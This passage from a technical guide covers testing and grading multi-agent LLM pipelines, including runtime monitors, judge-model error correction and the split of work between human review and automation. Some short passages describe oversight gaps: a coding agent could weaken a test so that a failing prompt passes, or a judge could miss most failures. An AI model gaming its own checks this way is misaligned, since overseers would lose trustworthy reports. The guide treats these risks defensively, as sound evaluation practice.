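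MAST's categories don't fully separate faults inside an agent from faults between agents. For example, an agent can act against its own reasoning whatever the other agents do. A tester can sort the failure modes by whether testing one agent, with the others mocked, could reveal them. Such a test can show that the refund agent disobeys the $200 limit, but probably not that the order checker withholds information. If the order checker never mentions an earlier partial refund, its own tests will pass unless someone thought to require that information, and the refund agent's tests will pass because their mocks don't include an earlier refund.

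Verification faults often involve two agents as well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

### From four pass rates to one

If each of the shop's four agents succeeds 97% of the time and their failures are independent, the pipeline succeeds 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). Without independence, its success rate could be anywhere from 88% to 97%.

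Consider 100 requests, on which each agent fails three times. If no two agents ever fail on the same request, 12 requests go wrong and the pipeline succeeds on 88. If all four fail on the same three requests, it succeeds on 97. In general, for m agents with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the pipeline's success rate lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest of p₁ to pₘ

So 88.5% is close to the worst case. A chain's success rate is usually higher than the product of its agents' success rates, because agents tend to fail on the same requests. If a customer places two orders in one day and then writes "refund my last order", the message may mislead the router, the order checker and the refund agent. Agents that share a model may also misread the same sentence in the same way.

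The range holds only if the 97% figures describe how the agents perform on the inputs they receive in the pipeline. Tests with mocked neighbours don't measure that. Both agents could pass all their own tests while the pipeline still mishandled every order that exceeds $200 only because of the delivery fee.

### How often agents fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the dependence between two agents. In 18,000 retail and financial tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and code checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The researchers varied the second agent's model, running 6,000 tasks with each one.

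| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| A model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.5% |

When both agents used the same model, they both succeeded on 60% of tasks. If their successes had been independent, the figure would have been 38%. Bad handoffs probably explain part of the difference, since the second agent worked from the first one's output. But agents that did not see each other's output also tended to fail on the same tasks.

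An agent is less likely to catch another's mistakes when the two tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose the shop adds a reviewer that checks every refund, and the refund agent and the reviewer each fail 3% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail on about one request in 1,100. If their failures overlap by 90%, as in the same-model experiment, both fail on about one in 35.

The 90% overlap came from agents that failed more than a third of their tasks, so it may not apply to better ones. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed only 1.7% of tasks and the overlap fell to 29%. Even then, both agents failed on 33 tasks, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

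Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence in all three arrangements of agents tested. Choosing a model from a different company did not consistently help further. These comparisons included only one replacement model of each kind, and the replacements also differed in ability, so they are weak evidence about whether the vendor matters. The shop should still give a reviewer a different model from the refund agent's.

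Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate for a whole system without assuming that its agents fail independently. The simple formula, which uses only each agent's own success rate, often gives a minimum too low to be useful. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, it gives 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. The researchers therefore measure how often pairs and triples of agents succeed on the same tasks, then search for the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements.

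In a test of this calculation on 717 tasks with four agents working in parallel, results from pairs of agents alone guaranteed that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks. Adding results from triples raised the guarantee to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and an ordinary confidence bound on that rate would guarantee about 50%. Running the whole pipeline and counting the successes is therefore the better choice for a team that can do it. The calculation is useful when a team has tested its agents in small groups but never all together. Either guarantee covers only the models and kinds of task tested, so a team that changes a model has to measure again.

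### A contract for the order record

A contract states what a component may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. Two agents fit together when the first one's guarantee covers everything the second one assumes. In logical notation, where ⇒ means "implies":

order checker's guarantee ⇒ refund agent's assumption

A guarantee can be stricter than the next agent needs, but not looser. Here is the contract for the record that the order checker sends to the refund agent:

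| | Order checker guarantees | Refund agent assumes | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | It is the one the customer named | It is the one the customer named | Yes |
| Age of the data | Less than one minute | Less than one hour | Yes |
| Earlier refunds | A list, empty if there were none | A list, empty if there were none | Yes |
| Total | The price of the goods, in dollars | Everything the customer paid, including delivery, in dollars | No |

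Writing the two columns side by side exposes the mismatch before anyone runs a test. Without the contract, the agents' own tests would miss it:

| Test | Input | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order checker alone | Goods $195, delivery $10 | Total of $195 | Pass |
| Refund agent alone | Mocked record with a total of $205 | Handover to a person | Pass |
| Both agents together | Goods $195, delivery $10 | Handover to a person | Fail: the agent pays $195 |

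The shop can fix this by having the order checker include delivery in the total, and changing that agent's own test to expect $205.

The contract also makes it possible to check the existing tests without running a model again. Every record that the order checker produced in its tests should satisfy the refund agent's assumptions, and every mocked record in the refund agent's tests should be one that the order checker could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that when an agent recovers from an error, its output must still satisfy the next agent's assumptions. For example, if a lookup fails and the order checker falls back on yesterday's copy of the database, it breaks the refund agent's assumption that the record is no more than an hour old.

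The shop should also test how the refund agent handles a record that breaks the contract. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests taking a correct output from a clean run and altering it to imitate one of MAST's failure modes. The shop could delete the list of earlier refunds, or substitute the record of a different order, and check that the refund agent stops without paying. The same work warns that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it, so it is better to stop a bad record at the first handoff.

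Code can do some of this checking in production. *Maat* (2026) describes software that checks each handoff for missing fields and for names or other details that change between agents. This software would catch a missing total, but probably not a total of $195, which is present and stays the same between agents.

### Enforcing contracts during a run

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which turns contracts into rules about the sequence of an agent's tool calls. One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check:

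(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The agent must not make a refund before it has made the required check. A small program reads the tool calls one at a time and detects any breach of this rule. The same program can block a forbidden call in production or grade a recorded trace, and it always gives the same verdict on the same trace.

Each contract separates the agent's guarantee from the assumptions about its environment, including other agents. If the order checker sends a record that breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can report a bad input instead of a fault in the refund agent.

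Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written procedure. They used 40 tasks from each of seven areas, such as banking and hotels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model that judges every call | 24% | 98% |
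| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its verdict doesn't depend on the agent's model.

ContrAgent can enforce only the rules written for it. It detected about 75% of 5,435 recorded traces that broke a procedure, and the researchers attribute nearly all the misses to rules that their contracts didn't cover. It also checks only what appears in tool calls. If its contract for the refund agent covered only the identity check and the $200 limit, it would allow the $195 payment. The results concern single agents, because the researchers leave combining contracts across several agents to future work.

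*MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole multi-agent system against a specification file, in which developers list the agents, their tools and the permitted handoffs. The software checks the file's structure before a run, blocks any tool call or handoff that the file doesn't permit during the run, and compares the trace with the specification afterwards. For the shop, the file could allow the router to contact the order checker but not the refund tool.

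The Cisco team tested the controls on a travel planner in which a coordinating agent delegates to three specialists. On six ordinary queries, the controls never intervened and the traces matched those from runs without them. The team then changed one query's destination to a prohibited city. A filter blocked one specialist's database lookup, and the other three agents behaved exactly as before. Together, the checks took 0.12% of the time per query.

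The MAS-Lab experiment is more a demonstration than a test. The runs with and without controls used the same stored model replies, so the traces could differ only if a control intervened. The experiment also used too few queries to show how many real faults MAS-Lab would find.

### Message format and behaviour

Agents from different developers need a common message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides one for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) provides one for messages between agents. A conformance suite for such a protocol may check that messages contain the required fields, that values have the right types, and that software reports errors as the protocol specifies.

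The order checker's record could pass all those checks with a total of $195, because the total is a number in the right field. Checking against a protocol can't show whether that total should include delivery, so the shop has to test for behavioural conformance against its own contract.

Augé and colleagues recommend testing behaviour first, with all the agents on one machine and no network between them, and then running a smaller set of tests over the real protocol. The agents stay the same in both stages, so any new failure probably comes from the connection. Augé's team plans to add conformance tests for MCP and A2A to MAS-Lab but has not released them.

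### Contradictions between prompts

A team can find some mismatches in the prompts without running the agents. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) reports repeated audits of AEGIS, a production system in which seven Claude agents process software tickets. Each agent has its own prompt file, and all seven share a file of common rules, for a total of about 7,150 lines.

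In each round, Claude agents used a checklist to search the files for contradictions, and Calboreanu then had the problems fixed. The nine rounds found 51 defects in total (15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0). Many were minor, such as outdated version numbers. Calboreanu rated five as severe, all of them mismatches between the data one agent sent and the data another expected. In one, the third agent wrote a field called "priority_score" while the fourth looked for "fix_priority". The fourth agent could have ended up with an empty list and no error message.

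The auditors found none of the five in the first three rounds. They read one file at a time in the first two rounds and didn't systematically compare senders with receivers until the fourth. An auditor who reads a single file can't see that another file uses a different name. Some repairs also caused new contradictions. For example, removing a setting in one round made an entry elsewhere wrong, because that entry still referred to the old arrangement.

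Claude had both written and audited the prompts, so it might have overlooked its own habitual mistakes. To test this, Calboreanu planted five defects in a small set of invented prompts and had four models audit them three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the mismatch between agents in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed an outdated reference in all three. Using more than one model is a good idea because some missed defects that others found.

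The study covers only one system and doesn't show that the repairs made it work better. Calboreanu also never tried reading all eight files together from the start, which might have taken far fewer than nine rounds. The shop has only four prompts, so it can give them all to an auditor at once, and it should follow Calboreanu's advice to continue until two rounds in a row find nothing. But an audit can find only problems that are visible in the text of the prompts. If the prompts for the order checker and the refund agent both use the phrase "the total", the wording matches, and only a test order with a delivery fee will reveal that the agents mean different things by it.

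### Finding the responsible agent

When an end-to-end test fails, the team has to find where the fault began. Reading the trace helps, but people can disagree about which step was at fault. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for the earliest step worth correcting in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs.

Substitution gives firmer evidence. The shop replaces one agent's output with a correct one, keeps the recorded outputs of the agents before it, and runs the later agents for real. It then repeats this for the next agent in the pipeline. For the coffee machine, the results might look like this:

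| Agent replaced | Substituted output | Correct outcomes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Router | Sends the request to the order checker | 0 |
| Order checker | Record with a total of $205 | 10 |
| Refund agent | Handover to a person | 10 |

Replacing the refund agent also produces the right outcome, but only because the tester has supplied the right decision. The shop should start with the earliest agent whose replacement repairs the outcome, which here is the order checker, and compare that agent's original output with the contract. The contract guaranteed only the price of the goods, and the order checker's output met it, so the shop needs to correct the contract before it corrects the agent. If the contract had required the total to include delivery, the order checker would be at fault.

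The test needs several runs per substitution because a failed pipeline may succeed the next time by chance. Luan and colleagues measured how often failures recurred in three multi-agent frameworks doing web tasks, with the model at temperature zero. Rerunning everything reproduced the original failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point, and running only the rest, raised this to 81%.

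The researchers also tried to repair the failures. Restarting the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed attempt, fixed at most 6.9% of them within three attempts, while a single correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.2%. The correction was an instruction to the agent, which could fail to follow it or make another mistake. Replacing the agent's output with a known-good one removes that uncertainty, but someone has to write the replacement.

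Replacing one agent at a time can miss a second fault. If the order checker reports the wrong total and the refund agent also ignores the limit, correcting the total does not fix the result, and the search first succeeds when it replaces the refund agent. The shop should therefore repeat the search after each repair.

Some failures don't come from a single bad output. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, describes a run in which the agents produced a correct solution but never reached the state that would end the task, so the run timed out. In such a case, the team should examine the rule for ending the task and which agent has to apply it.

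## Dividing the work between human reviewers and automated tests

Testing four agents and the handoffs between them produces far more output than the shop's staff can read. If each agent has 50 tests and each test runs 20 times, testing one change to the pipeline produces 4 × 50 × 20 = 4,000 outputs. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. One minute is optimistic, since a reviewer has to read the trace to check whether the refund agent verified identity.

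Code and judge models can grade the same outputs cheaply. Even grading all 4,000 with a judge model would cost about $76, at the 1.9 cents per trace that Sharma and colleagues report for AgentPex.

People who favour automation argue that nothing else can keep pace with agents. Sharma and colleagues consider manual review infeasible because a real deployment can generate thousands of traces a day. A developer who had to wait eight days for a review of each edit would probably stop requesting reviews.

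People who favour human review argue that a test can detect only a fault that someone has already thought of. Suppose a customer returns a gift because the person it was for has died, and the reply writer begins with "Great news!" The refund is correct and the reply breaks no written rule, but any staff member who read it would object.

### Criteria that change as people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced practitioners decide what counted as a good output. The practitioners used the researchers' tool, EvalGen, which suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. The prompt they evaluated extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

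Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. One noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave just "Nike", and had to work out whether hashtags were acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most entities. That looks more like lowering the standard to suit the model than discovering a requirement. A reviewer at the shop who reads 50 refunds without an identity check might similarly start to think that regular customers don't need one. Reviewers should be free to propose a change to a mandatory rule, but should keep grading by the old rule until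 someone approves the new one.

The sessions lasted about an hour and covered one main task, so the study can't show how common drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because a new model or prompt can always produce outputs that raise new questions.

Human grading was also unreliable in some cases. Several participants didn't trust themselves to judge whether an output met a word limit, which code can check exactly. One participant marked outputs as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades.

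### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Software projects provide better measurements of what tests miss, because their maintainers (the people who approve changes) already review code that has passed automated tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

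Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems and three had poor documentation. One had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would take an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such tasks from scratch.

The model is old and the sample is very small. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. Most of the problems were also of familiar kinds, such as formatting, which a program can check, and documentation, which a written rule can require. The study is therefore good evidence that those tests were incomplete, but weaker evidence that a person must read every output.

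In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four actual maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, the model scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones.

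METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is also increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems in training.

The 68% approval rate is as useful to the shop as the 24-point gap. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, though they rated those changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. Careful reviewers can evidently disagree about finishing touches, so one person's verdict is also an imperfect standard for evaluating a judge model.

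### Having experts write the criteria once

A newer benchmark combines expert judgement with automatic grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task, deciding what would make them refuse to merge a solution. Code and judge models then apply those criteria to every new solution, so the maintainers' work does not grow with the number of solutions graded.

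Each author had to imitate a lazy programmer and try to pass the criteria with a deliberately wrong solution, then write a valid but unusual solution and check that it didn't fail. The shop could test the criteria for its reply writer the same way, by checking that a warm message promising the wrong refund fails and a blunt but entirely correct message passes.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adds stricter criteria for thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. When Cognition published the new version in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. A solution's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails an essential one, so these percentages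 aren't the share of solutions that maintainers would merge.

Cognition's checks also suggest that models can notice unforeseen faults. While auditing the tasks, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's own code. A person reviewed the finding before Cognition reported it to the maintainers. The shop could likewise ask a model to read traces and list anything odd, then have its staff decide which oddities are faults.

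### Evaluations written by coding assistants

If models can find faults, a team might ask one to design the whole evaluation. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 agents in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They gave the coding assistant Claude Code each agent's source code and recorded traces, and asked it to write a program to evaluate that agent. They made two requests per agent, one general and one specific, or 40 in total.

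An evaluation succeeded if it ran the first time and produced meaningful results. When the assistant, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned the evaluation before writing it, only 30% succeeded. It went wrong in several ways:

- It wrote about 12 separate measures per agent, often of speed or text length instead of success at the task.
- Some programs ran but gave every trace a score of zero, because they had misread the format of the traces.
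- Others used the agent's own answers as the correct answers, so the score was the same whatever the agent did.
- Plans described sensible criteria, but the code only counted keywords. One program graded travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

The researchers' own system, EvalAgent, gave the assistant reusable code, current documentation for software libraries, and instructions for designing evaluations. It succeeded 65% of the time, and three human experts preferred its evaluations in 79.5% of comparisons. Much of the improvement came from the documentation, since the success rate fell to 20% without it. A default setting in one library caused nine of the full system's 14 failures.

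Current models probably write working code more often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But a program can run and still give wrong verdicts, and the 65% doesn't measure how often the verdicts were right. For the shop, the plan might be to check whether the reply promises a refund that the refund agent denied, while the code searches for the word "refund". That check would flag "we can't refund this order" and miss "you'll have your money back by Friday".

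A person who approved only the plan would not notice the problem, and another model might not either. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to compare pairs of evaluations. It agreed with the human majority on the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases, but it agreed in only 60% of cases on which evaluation's code followed its plan more closely. The shop should therefore try any new check on a few replies it already knows are good or bad.

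### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge model grades all 4,000 outputs and flags 8% of them as failures. From earlier comparisons with human verdicts, the shop knows that the judge catches 85% of real failures and clears 95% of good outputs. It therefore raises a false alarm on the other 5% of good outputs. If f is the true failure rate, the flagged share is

0.08 = 0.85f + 0.05(1 − f)

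which gives f = 0.03 / 0.80 = 3.75%. The true failure rate is less than half the flagged share.

| | Failures | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 128 | 192 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 3,658 | 3,680 |
| Total | 150 | 3,850 | 4,000 |

So 60% of the flags are false alarms, and about 22 failures go unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from medical statistics. In general,

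true failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The error rates in the example are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%).

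The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge clears 93% of good outputs instead of 95%, the true failure rate is 1.3%. If it clears 97%, the rate is 6.1%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the shop had measured its judge on 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the interval for the true failure rate would run from 0% to about 8%. With 1,000 good outputs and the same 100 failures, it would run from about 1.7% to 5.7%. Measuring the judge on more good outputs helps because nearly all the shop's outputs are good, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects thousands of verdicts. These intervals are still too narrow because they treat the 20 runs of each test as independent.

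The correction can produce impossible rates when there are very few human verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a set of film recommendations with only three examples of one kind of output, for which three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Finding 100 real failures is also slow, since at a failure rate of 3.75% a reviewer would have to read about 2,700 randomly chosen outputs. The shop can instead use old failures and outputs from deliberately faulty prompts, but these may be easier for the judge to detect than new failures.

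### Rechecking the judge after a change

A judge's error rates also depend on whose work it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as its catch rate plus its clearance rate minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. The shop's judge scores 0.80. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the less accurate one appear better, with high apparent confidence.

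This could easily affect a regression test. Suppose a new version of the reply writer fails just as often as the old one but writes in a style that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The judge would flag 9.9% of its replies, and the old correction would turn that into an estimated failure rate of 6.2%, up from 3.75%. The shop might then block a version that was no worse. Before trusting a comparison, it should have people grade some outputs from each version to check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

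### Why reviewers must read unflagged outputs

If the shop reads only the flagged outputs, it can't learn how many failures its judge misses. Suppose the judge catches 48% of failures instead of 85%, but still flags 5% of good outputs and 320 of the 4,000 outputs in total.

| | Judge catches 85% | Judge catches 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are real failures | 128 | 134 |
| Flags that are false alarms | 192 | 186 |
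| Failures that it didn't flag | 22 | 145 |

A reviewer who read all 320 flagged outputs would see almost the same results from both judges, although one judge misses more than six times as many failures as the other. A random sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain about four failures with the weaker judge and fewer than one with the better one.

At one threshold, AgentPex's judge for output rules flagged only 48% of the traces in which the agent failed its task, partly because the judge can't detect errors in the database.

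People don't seem to read unflagged outputs unless someone asks them to. In the EvalGen study, nine participants saw a table with the verdicts on all 100 outputs. Eight of them assessed the checks by looking at the outputs that had failed. Only one went through the table row by row, which can also reveal bad outputs that the checks had passed.

A sample of 100 unflagged outputs is still too small to measure a low rate of missed failures. With the better judge, the sample would contain no failures 54% of the time, and the shop would need to read about 490 unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A sample of 100 is more useful for finding a kind of fault that the judge always misses. If such a fault affected 3% of the unflagged outputs, the sample would include an example about 95% of the time.

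The sample should come from 100 different tests, since the runs of one test resemble each other. Reviewers should also read some production traces, because customers will raise situations that no tester thought of.

Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the judge's. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreeing. The shop can put flagged and unflagged outputs in the same queue and reveal the judge's verdict only after the reviewer has answered.

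### Alert fatigue

If most alarms are false, reviewers may stop reading them carefully. Sharma and colleagues warn of this alert fatigue if a tool like AgentPex checks every production trace and reports minor faults of style alongside security breaches. They argue the point without measuring it, but the arithmetic supports them. With the same judge, the share of flags that are real falls as the agent improves:

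| True failure rate | Flags per 4,000 outputs | Real failures among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 320 | 128 | 40% |
| 1% | 232 | 34 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 203 | 3 | 2% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 60 flags for each real failure. The judge would be no worse than before, but its reports would be almost useless without further sorting.

Sharma and colleagues suggest ranking flags by severity, merging duplicates and showing developers trends instead of individual events. Merging would help a lot with faults like the 449 messages in which Claude combined text with a tool call, because a person needs to decide only once whether that matters.

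The shop could also send each flag to a second judge and keep only those it confirms. If the judges' errors were independent and the second judge had the same error rates, this would cut the 192 false alarms to about 10 but also discard about 19 of the 128 real failures. That loss may be acceptable for the one-sentence reason, but not for identity checks. The judges may also make the same mistakes, and then the second would remove fewer false alarms.

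### When AI writes the prompt, the tests and the grades

A coding agent that edits the refund agent's prompt, writes its tests and supplies the judge's instructions can repeat the same misreading in all three. TDAD has the same risk because one model filled every role. If the coding agent wrongly assumes that the $200 limit excludes delivery, every test would pass even though the refund agent would pay $205, including delivery, without asking anyone.

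Shankar and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers announced that GPT-4 could ace MIT's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Within hours, critics showed that the result relied too heavily on GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

Using a judge from a different company doesn't remove the danger, because that judge would still receive the wrong instructions. A judge from the same company also isn't always biased. In the study of recommendations, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, but its net error was almost the same on that model's output (4.1 points) as on the others' (3.9 points). To address the concern about circularity, the study checked the judge against human verdicts and reported the remaining errors.

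The shop needs a source of truth that the coding agent didn't write. The most important one is a specification that a person has approved, with examples such as the order with $195 of goods and a $10 delivery fee. Reviewers should grade their sample against that specification rather than the prompt.

### An allocation procedure

The shop could divide the work as follows:

1. Someone who knows the refund policy approves the specification and every later change to it.
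2. A person approves each change to a test, a mock, a threshold or a judge's instructions. The reviewer should see these changes separately from edits to the prompt, so that nobody can make a failing prompt pass by quietly weakening its test.
3. Code grades every output that it can, and a judge model grades the rest.
4. Reviewers read every flagged breach of a mandatory rule, along with every output on which two graders disagree. If the reviewers disagree too, the person responsible for the specification decides.
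5. Software groups the remaining flags by cause, and reviewers read a few from each group.
6. Reviewers grade a random sample of unflagged outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
7. When reviewers find a new kind of fault, someone adds a rule if the specification lacks one, writes a test for it, and searches stored traces for earlier cases.

For the 4,000 outputs, suppose 40 of the 320 flags are severe or disputed and the other 280 fall into 20 groups. The reading might then take seven hours instead of 67:

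| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve changes to rules and tests | One set of changes | 1 hour |
| Read severe or disputed cases | 40 traces, 5 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Read examples of minor flags | 3 from each of 20 groups, 1 minute each | 1 hour |
| Grade unflagged outputs | 100 outputs, 1 minute each | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Seven hours of review is reasonable before a release but too long for every small edit. For a small edit, the shop could approve any changes to the tests and read only the severe failures, then do the rest of the review before the release. If even the severe failures take too long to read, the version probably isn't ready for review, and a developer should fix the most common fault first.

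A breach of a mandatory rule should block the release whether an automated check flags it or a reviewer finds it in the random sample. A breach found only in the sample also means the check for that rule missed a case, so the team should correct the check and rerun it on all the stored outputs.

When reviewers change a criterion, some of their earlier grades no longer apply. Suppose they decide that no reply about a bereavement should begin with "Great news!" Any such replies they previously marked as good now count as failures, but a judge that flags them would appear to be raising false alarms when compared with the old grades. The shop should regrade the affected outputs before using them to measure the judge again.

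Over several releases, the number of flags should fall as developers fix faults and replace vague criteria with precise tests. The shop should keep the random sample at the same size, because fewer flags can mean that the agents have improved or that the judge is missing more of their failures.
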